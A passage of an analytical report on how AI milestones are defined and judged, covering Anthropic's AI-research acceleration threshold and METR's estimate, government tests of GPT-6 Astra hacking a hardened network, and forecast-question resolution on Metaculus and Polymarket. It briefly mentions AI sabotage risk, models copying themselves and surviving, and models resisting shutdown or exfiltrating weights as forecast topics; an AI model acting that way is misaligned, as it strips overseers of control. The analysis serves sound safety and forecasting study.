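| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
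| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that it means progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress at double both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate observed without it |

April's distinction matters because researchers can double their coding productivity without doubling AI progress, since they still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

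The July version addresses a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 40 percent of its earlier rate without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, and that AI brought it back to 100 percent. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that. The reasoning is sound for that purpose. But the company would depend on AI for most of its progress, and other dangers, such as sabotage by the AI, would be just as serious as if progress had sped up. Anthropic has a separate threshold for those dangers.

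Anthropic's February rewrite also removed the threshold for entry-level research. The nearest equivalent now requires a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, which is a far higher bar. Anthropic acknowledges that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its next risk report, the company assessed itself against wording that had taken effect on 8 July, one week before the date the report covered.

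### METR's estimate

METR investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

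The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

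The threshold, a factor of two, is in the middle of all these ranges, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The threshold also concerns overall capability, and AI does best on well-specified tasks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate. On a simple reading, AI then accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have run at 1.18 times the old rate. That means AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would "expect" without much AI help, but doesn't specify whether that rate includes the effect of its recent growth in staff and computing. Including that growth lowers the estimated speedup from 1.9, which is almost exactly at the policy's threshold of a doubling, to about 1.6, which is well short of it.

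In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Few outsiders can check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

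The redactions in Anthropic's August risk report hid how close its estimate of AI's effect on research speed was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was accurate, but would have been much more informative if it had said "about two".

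METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

### Declaring the threshold met on expectation

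Anthropic announced its decision in the filings for its initial public offering. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and an amended filing said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic declared the threshold met. The reasons it gave were its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not its observations of current ones.

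The two statements are compatible because the threshold requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores for a new model reflect research that finished months earlier, so a company that waited for them would apply its safeguards late. The threshold is meant to catch runaway progress, and missing it would be much worse than a false alarm.

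However, nobody outside Anthropic can test such an expectation yet. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner also notes that forecasts for future models are among the material METR couldn't publish. Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful. But a court would struggle to find an honest forecast false.

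It's also unclear what the declaration triggers. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to publish risk reports that an outside party reviews. But some of its firmest commitments, such as delaying development if necessary when it has a clear lead over competitors, depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but its newest released model hasn't, the policy could be read to mean either that these commitments apply or that they don't. The July wording was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

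Crossing the threshold would have restricted Anthropic more under its older policy, which committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when the admission doesn't force it to stop. That probably makes its reports more honest, but it also means the threshold restrains the company less.

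### A clearer case in cyber security

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability is much easier to interpret. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes running both models against its hardest simulated company network. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted any way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, doing original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

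The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results mainly concern the part of the definition about novel attacks on hardened targets by a model given a general goal. They are weaker evidence about "many" real-world critical systems, because the test used one simulated network.

The institute's evaluation had other limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring ability but overstates what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. No active defenders were trying to stop the models, and another evaluation suggests that their absence matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on the company's network attack tests but only 52 percent on evading detection,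 almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent.

Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, which seems to contradict the institute's findings. But the evaluators used different targets, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how hardened a system has to be. The institute's test is still much harder to dispute than METR's estimate, because breaking into a network demonstrates the capability directly. A claim that progress has doubled depends on an estimate of what progress would have been otherwise.

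### Who gets to move the line

Critics object that companies write their own thresholds, interpret them and revise them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time. Anthropic explained that the threats in question came mostly from large numbers of users, not from theft. That may well be right, but a company with a launch approaching is badly placed to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while deciding whether Astra had reached the highest level.

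The companies can reply that a fixed test soon stops being informative. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Astra scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* A threshold tied to the old version could no longer distinguish Astra from a more capable model. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for no longer naming its tests in advance, saying they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Threshold definitions can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive, but later decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify them.

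This is a strong argument for replacing tests, but a weaker one for rewording thresholds. A better hacking test still measures hacking, whereas a new definition of "dramatic acceleration" can change whether a model crosses the threshold without any new evidence about the model. Some rewording is unavoidable, and some of Anthropic's revisions have made the company more accountable. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. But a company could announce a new threshold well before it assessed the next model, and publish that model's result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the revision had changed the result.

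### What state law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must follow that framework, so a company that ignored its own threshold would be breaking the law. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

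SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds, so a company can choose vague or lenient ones that are easy to comply with. The document that binds a company may also not be its best-known policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't adopt the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise has its own risk tiers, including ones for cyber offence and loss of control, separate from the levels in the *Preparedness Framework*.

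The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make it harder for a company to skip a test or misreport a score. Auditors will probably find procedures much easier to check than judgments. They could use dated records to check whether a company ran its evaluations before release and whether the right executives signed the result. To decide whether it was wrong to call a 1.97-fold acceleration "less than a factor of 2", they would need the private data and a standard for how much a summary may leave out.

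## Ambiguous and annulled forecast questions

An auditor who can't tell whether a company crossed its own threshold can report that the evidence was inconclusive, but a forecasting platform has to produce scores. When the correct resolution is unclear, the platform must either favour some forecasters over others or score nobody. Metaculus has two outcomes that leave a question unscored, "ambiguous" and "annulled".

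### Unclear facts and unfit questions

Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Until April 2023 it called both results Ambiguous.

In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August rescored the predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra had thought it about 80 percent likely that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for around 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. By August AI seemed able to do each part of the task, but Cotra knew of no documented case of it organising such a party and marked the prediction as unclear. In Metaculus's terms the prediction was ambiguous, because better evidence could settle it.

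The other prediction, at about 20 percent, was that AI could write from scratch a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open problems with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra called this result ambiguous too, though "beaten in spirit", because the prediction had mostly been about the mathematics. More evidence wouldn't have helped much, because the wording assumed that whoever can prove a theorem can also write it up, and that assumption failed much as the one behind "mother" did. On Metaculus, this forecast would have been a candidate for annulment.

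Ambiguous resolution and annulment can overlap. Metaculus classifies a question as Ambiguous when its data source disappears, and annuls it when the source changes its method. If a company stopped publishing the benchmark score that a question relied on, the question could fit either category, because the facts would be missing and an assumption would have failed. The choice doesn't affect forecasters' scores, since neither outcome is scored.

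### Three reasons for annulment

Some questions are underspecified, meaning their criteria don't cover every outcome. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than people. If an article found the software better in a few domains but worse in most, the criteria wouldn't determine how the question should resolve.

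Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) concerned laws requiring AI systems that emulate humans to disclose that they are AI. The title didn't specify a country or whether "in place" meant adopted or in force. By the end of 2024, the EU had adopted such a requirement, but it wasn't due to apply until August 2026. Fine print can resolve such ambiguities, but Metaculus eventually annulled the question, on which 213 people had forecast.

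Other questions rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. RyanBeck (2023) asked on Metaculus, in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, when the team would produce a model or a new feature. Altman returned to OpenAI almost immediately, and Metaculus annulled the question eight days after it opened.

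The assumption can also be false from the start. Metaculus's question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after the contest was last held, and Metaculus closed it within five weeks. The official result is Ambiguous because annulment didn't exist yet, although the facts were clear. The five forecasters' median date was July 2031, and they gave only a 0.5 percent chance to any date after 2100, so they had barely allowed for the medal never being won.

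Metaculus' *Will Facebook implement a feature to explain their news feed algorithm* (2021) was written by someone who didn't know that Facebook already had such a feature. Metaculus could have read the question as being about the next such feature. It says it would do this for a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city, which common sense takes to mean the next one after 1945. But it took the Facebook question to be about the first such feature, and resolved it as Ambiguous.

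The third reason for annulment is that the criteria don't make clear how a question could resolve No. An example would be a question about whether anyone will steal the parameters of a leading American AI model before 2028. It would resolve Yes if a theft became public. If none did, there may have been no theft, or a theft may have gone undetected. Unless the criteria count the lack of a publicly known theft as a No, annulment is then the only realistic result.

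Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. Officials could have confirmed that such a model existed, but if they said nothing, there might have been no such model or they might have been keeping a company's report confidential. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the question may also have relied on an assumption that no longer held. Metaculus annulled the question when the median forecast was 90 percent.

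### What an unscored outcome does to a forecast

The possibility of annulment changes the number a forecaster should report. Suppose a forecaster thinks a question has a 30 percent chance of resolving Yes, a 50 percent chance of No and a 20 percent chance of annulment. The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, penalises the squared distance between the forecast p and the result, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Annulment brings no penalty, so the expected penalty is

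0.30 × (1 − p)² + 0.50 × p²

and it is smallest when

p = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%.

The logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses lead to the same answer, so the forecaster should report 37.5 percent despite giving Yes only a 30 percent chance. A second forecaster who also gives Yes 30 percent, but gives No 30 percent and annulment 40 percent, should report 50 percent. Their different reports would look like a disagreement about the event, although they disagree only about the question's wording.

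The chance of annulment matters little for most questions. If it is 8 percent, a forecast of 50 percent means a 46 percent chance of Yes and a 46 percent chance of No. It could matter much more for questions about contested concepts, where annulment may be one of the more likely outcomes.

Metaculus uses the same effect deliberately in its conditional questions. In *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters predicted when AGI would arrive if the labs did so (median May 2030) and if they didn't (median April 2028). The labs didn't, so Metaculus annulled the first branch. Readers of that page could see the condition for each date. An ordinary forecast also depends on a condition, that Metaculus will be able to resolve the question, but few readers are likely to think of it.

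When a question can't resolve No, the formula gives p = 100 percent, however unlikely a Yes is. For the question about stolen parameters, suppose the chance of a public theft is 5 percent. A forecaster who honestly reports 5 percent is scored only if the theft happens, and then gets a penalty of 0.95², or about 0.90 out of 1. A forecaster who reports 100 percent gets no penalty whether or not it happens. This incentive may have contributed to the 90 percent forecast on the 10^26 question, though many forecasters could have expected a company to train such a model.

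Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a way to separate doubt about the outcome from doubt about whether the question is valid. The prediction market Augur sells a contract that pays out if a question turns out to be invalid, so its price indicates how likely traders think that is. Traders can also profit from spotting bad wording early. But people can profit from deliberately writing invalid questions too, and scammers did something similar on an earlier version of Augur. Metaculus could instead pair each question with a second one asking whether the first will go unscored, but that would double the number of questions.

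Annulling doubtful questions can also distort a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance. Eighty of the questions have clear answers, and 64 of those events happen, which is exactly 80 percent. The platform annuls the other 20 as boundary cases, though a careful judge would have found that 8 of those events happened. The published record looks perfect, but only 72 of the 100 events happened, so the forecaster was overconfident. If more than 16 of the 20 boundary events had happened, the record would instead hide underconfidence. Annulling questions at random would introduce no bias, but a question about AGI is much more likely to end in a dispute over wording than a question about a share price. A good record on resolved questions is therefore weak evidence about how well the forecaster did on annulled ones.

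### Fairness and what it costs

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract, in which forecasters agree to a scoring method when they take part. If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, any verdict gives one of them a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus also points out that such forecasts are poor information, because they answer different questions.

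A 2016 bet shows what can happen when a question can't be annulled. Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product, such as meat grown from cells, for less than $100. Gil recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling, or as selling regularly. One possible case was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. The two brought in an arbiter, who reached a verdict but wasn't certain it was correct, so the result is weak evidence of which bettor was the better forecaster.

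The Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that voiding a question wastes people's work, and that finding the fairest answer is usually worth the effort. On Manifold, an N/A question is unscored and traders get their play money back. The post treats lobbying for N/A as a possible reason to refuse it, which makes sense because traders who expect to lose have the most to gain from a refund. It still accepts that N/A is sometimes the least unfair result.

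More seriously, annulment removes the questions where the concept was most in doubt. Metaculus annulled a question about when an AI program would be better than humans at forecasting on the site, after 185 people had made forecasts and left 97 comments. "Better than humans" could mean better than the typical user, the combined forecast of all users, or the best professionals. The median forecast was August 2032. On a narrower question, the forecast was a 98 percent chance that AI would beat professional forecasters in a tournament by 2030.

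Lawrence (2023) asked about scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*. "Few-shot" means that the model sees some worked examples first, and scores obtained with different numbers of examples aren't strictly comparable. Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, so forecasters got no credit even if they were right. The median forecast at the time was a date in May 2025, which means most forecasters thought the event had probably already happened.

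Annulling a question is probably right when its resolution depends on an arbitrary reading, since scoring it would mostly add luck to the scores. The platform could still publish how the question would have resolved under each reasonable reading, which is often what readers most want to know about a contested concept.

### Definite answers that miss the point

Many badly written questions are never annulled, because they produce a definite answer. Parallel Forecast calls one kind of failure a "spurious resolution", in which an event meets the criteria but isn't what the question's author meant. Its AI example is a question about whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States took over Ford to save its car factories, the answer would be Yes, because Ford had a division that researched self-driving cars.

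A subtler problem is a trivial pathway, where the result depends mostly on something other than what the question's author wanted to learn about. A forecast of when AI will be superhuman at the game Angry Birds was meant to show how quickly AI was learning to reason about physical objects. But few researchers entered the yearly competition, and the best scores had declined, so the date depended mainly on whether someone with enough money and skill would work on it. Metaculus' *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (2021) had the same weakness. It used an old test of how well a model predicts the next word. Large developers had mostly stopped reporting results on that test before the deadline at the end of 2024, and Metaculus annulled the question.

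A question writer can also choose a bad threshold. A question about when machines will be able to do 100 percent of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999 percent, because a few unusual jobs could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of underwater basket weaving. A question about whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in 2020 is clear but uninformative, because the answer is obvious.

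Gil classes such failures as misalignment, a gap between a question's literal wording and what its author cares about. On the betting exchange Tradesports, people bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to provide it because the details were secret. The exchange therefore settled the bet as No.

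In that case the gap hurt the forecasters, but their predictions were useful to anyone who had used them to judge the risk of a launch. If the forecasters had seen the problem coming, they would have predicted the Department's behaviour instead, which would have served those users badly. Gil also notices that tight wording leaves less room for dispute, but also less room for a trusted arbiter to follow the author's intention when the wording departs from it.

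### How often questions fail

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a set of new questions needed annulment. AI agents at their company, FutureSearch, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025. Other agents checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve them. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December.

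In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved every question, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also assessed the 131 on which they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5. An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 by hand and concluded that 3 should have been annulled, only one of which the system had annulled.

To turn 3 out of 100 into a rate, Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every rate was equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary annulled question and one imaginary sound one:

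(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

They compare this annulment rate with a historical rate of about 8 percent on Metaculus and conclude that their system does better than human authors. But the estimate is based on three annulments, and its 95 percent interval, 1.1 to 8.4 percent, includes the Metaculus figure. Outside experts who read 149 of the generated questions in advance thought 12 of them, also 8 percent, were too flawed to resolve successfully.

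The generated questions also ran for about three months at most, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their assumptions much longer to fail. Bosse and colleagues sorted the generated questions into 12 topics, including court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza, but none was progress in AI. All three annulments were due to missing data, in one case because a government shutdown had interrupted data collection. None involved a dispute over a concept, so the 4 percent figure is a poor guide to how often questions about AGI or autonomy would fail.

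Of the models that resolved the questions, Opus 4.5 made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road-safety grants on its website during a set period. The Gemini agent looked at the current page, saw that someone had updated it during that period, and resolved the question. Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

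At a rate of 3.9 percent, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, so the system probably answered around 50 questions that it should have annulled. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were good or that the resolver failed to annul the bad ones.

"No" answers were harder to verify than "Yes" answers. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so the lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that the Treasury didn't add five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong. Many events in AI, such as a failed safety test inside a company, could also happen without being widely reported.

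### Wording that prevents annulment

Question writers can prevent many annulments by naming a fallback source. If a source becomes defunct, Metaculus's administrators try by default to replace it with an equivalent. The writer can override this default, so it helps to decide in advance whether the question is about what a particular source reports or about the underlying fact. Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* contrasts a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic, which depends on the announcement itself, with one about whether a year was the hottest on record according to NASA, for which another agency's data would do. Writers of questions about METR's time horizons need to make the same decision, because METR changes its set of tasks from time to time.

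A default outcome covers whatever the criteria leave out. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copies a Metaculus question that resolves Yes if one of the three companies announces, before 2026, that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, and "resolves as No otherwise". The question about stolen parameters lacked such a clear way to resolve No. A default also makes the forecast easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a default of No would add the 20 percent chance of annulment to the 50 percent chance of No, for a total of 70 percent, and the forecaster should report 30 percent, the actual chance of a Yes.

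Resolution criteria can produce answers that look wrong. The pause question would resolve No if a company stopped training for a year without announcing it, but Yes if it announced a pause of a single day, since the length doesn't matter. Defaulting to No also works badly when a source disappears, because the event may well have happened. It is better for the criteria to name a fallback source and use the default only if that fails too.

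Examples help define words that have no sharp boundary. *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, another Manifold copy of a Metaculus question, describes an "AI safety requirement" as one intended to prevent material harm from an AI system's general capabilities or misuse. Its examples include risk assessments, incident reporting and access controls. Non-examples exclude cases that fit the wording but not the purpose. The question about nationalising an AI lab needed only one non-example, a company whose main business is something else. The European Commission likewise named speech transcription as an exception when defining general-purpose models.

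None of this works if the question writer hasn't thought of the awkward case. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the writer imagines giving the question to a genuine clairvoyant and considers whether that person could give a definite answer. The guidelines list "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that does not easily pass. A clairvoyant could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know what counts as a goal or as supplying one.

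For such cases, the guidelines suggest asking several narrower questions instead. A question writer could ask whether a developer will report that a model copied its own parameters without permission, and whether a model will resist being shut down in a published test. Each could resolve clearly, though Gil warns that adding questions leaves forecasters with less attention for each. Metaculus also normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours questions about simple events over those about difficult concepts. Somebody must still decide how much each narrower answer counts towards the original question.

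## Who decides whether a criterion is met

On Metaculus, a member of staff nearly always decides whether a criterion is met. Elsewhere, the decision may fall to the question's author, an exchange, a crowd of anonymous voters or a judge. Different people can reach different results from the same wording, so anyone relying on a criterion for AGI also needs to know who will rule on it and what they stand to gain.

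### The deciders compared

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. They follow the written criteria wherever they can and normally ignore the background text. If an open question turns out to be unclear, they can clarify it, preferably early, because a late clarification that changes the meaning harms people who have already made forecasts. They can also correct a resolution afterwards. A user who first complains about the wording after a question has closed needs stronger evidence than one who complained earlier, which seems fair because by then everybody can tell which reading would improve their own score.

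Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions that could be among the most important 1 percent on the site. A council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, who chooses the result that best fits the question and its criteria. Councils are meant to reduce the number of ambiguous resolutions, but forecasters must partly predict what the members will think.

On Manifold, authors normally resolve their own questions and may also bet on them. An author knows the question's purpose better than anyone, but may also have the worst conflict of interest. Staff settle contracts at Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange. Polymarket, its main rival, puts disputes to a vote by holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token.

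| Decider | Expertise | Stake in the outcome | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus administrators | Reading criteria, less often the topic itself | The site's reputation | Common but not compulsory | Staff can re-resolve |
| Resolution Council | Can suit the topic | Depends on who sits on it | Depends on the question | No separate body |
| Manifold author | Knows the intent | May have bet | Optional | Moderators can step in |
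| Kalshi staff | The exchange's own rules | Fees and traders' goodwill | Usually a short notice | Internal review, regulator, courts |
| UMA token holders | None required | May have bet, and earn rewards for voting with the majority | None required | None after the vote |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission | Specialist staff | Political pressure, but no bet | Required for formal decisions | Courts |
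| Court | Law, with help from expert witnesses | Judges with a stake must withdraw | Written judgments, though juries give none | Usually a higher court |

No decider does best in every column. A court has the strongest safeguards but may take years, which is too slow for most forecast questions, while a Manifold author can give an answer in a minute.

### Zelensky's suit

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. It would settle as Yes if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit by 30 June, and No otherwise. The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source for deciding this.

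Zelensky had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion, but in late June he went to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and button-up shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted, "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night." Several news outlets also called the outfit a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

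Under UMA's system, a user proposes a result and puts up a bond, and the result stands unless someone challenges it. The first proposed result was Yes. Challengers forced a vote, and Polymarket added a note that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit. In early July, the token holders settled the market as No. Trading volume had reached about $237 million, but the losing traders lost much less because volume counts the same shares each time they change hands.

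"No" was a defensible answer, because the rules required a consensus and reporters had described the clothes in different ways. But those reporters were covering a summit, and few had reason to choose carefully between "suit" and "jacket". The rules didn't specify how many outlets make a consensus or whether a photo caption counts. They also left it unclear whether the answer depended on what the clothes were, with press reports as evidence, or on what the press called them. Token holders could have voted to pay both sides half, which would arguably have been more appropriate than either answer.

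Many traders who had bet on Yes blamed the voters instead of the wording. UMA weights votes by tokens held, so a few large holders can dominate a vote, and traders accused some of them of having bet on No. Nobody proved the accusation, but it was also hard to disprove because the accounts are anonymous and token holders can bet on the questions they decide.

### Minerals, a halftime show and the best AI model

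The evidence of concentrated voting is stronger in a smaller market from March 2025. Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The token holders settled the market as Yes, although Ukraine and the United States didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its own clarification but refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

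A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and takes some tokens from those who don't. The designers hoped voters would converge on the truth, since it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on without talking. When the truth is unclear or a large holder's view is known, the safest vote is the one other voters seem likely to choose.

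UMA's defenders also point out that bad rulings would make the token less valuable. But a large holder would bear only part of that loss, and could still profit from a dishonest ruling. Suppose all the tokens together are worth $100 million and a dishonest ruling would cut their value by a tenth. Someone with 5 percent of them would lose $500,000 of the $10 million total, and would come out ahead if they won more than that on a bet. In August 2025, UMA restricted who can propose results for Polymarket to a list of experienced users, but this didn't change who votes on disputes.

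Unclear words remain a problem even when professional staff decide. In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared during Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. She danced among other celebrities but had no solo. Kalshi and Polymarket had both taken bets on whether she would perform. Polymarket settled its market as Yes, while Kalshi decided that the outcome was too unclear to call. Kalshi closed its market at the last price before it halted trading, paying 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share, instead of the usual dollar for a winning share. Unlike a Metaculus annulment, this left some people richer and others poorer, depending on when they had bought.

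In August 2025, a Polymarket market asked which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month, and its rules left almost nothing to the judgment of whoever settled it. The rules defined "best" as the highest score on LMArena with "style control", an adjustment for length and formatting, switched off. LMArena bases its scores on votes by visitors, who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, the model went to the top of LMArena's default table, which included the adjustment, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still led without it. The market eventually settled for Google. Traders could argue that the setting was a poor way to choose the best model, and anyone who had looked only at the default table had reason to be annoyed, but the rules had fixed the setting in advance, so these objections couldn't affect the payout.

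### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The most valuable criterion for AGI was probably in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, essentially used OpenAI's 2018 definition, which was based on economically valuable work. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time, because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. They therefore probably had little reason to spend money on making it precise.

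By 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, the law professor Anthony Casey called it unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but saw no legal obstacle. He expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its nonprofit mission, since Microsoft's interests could conflict directly with that mission. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for start-ups, cited as a safeguard that most of the directors were meant to be independent and to own no shares in OpenAI.

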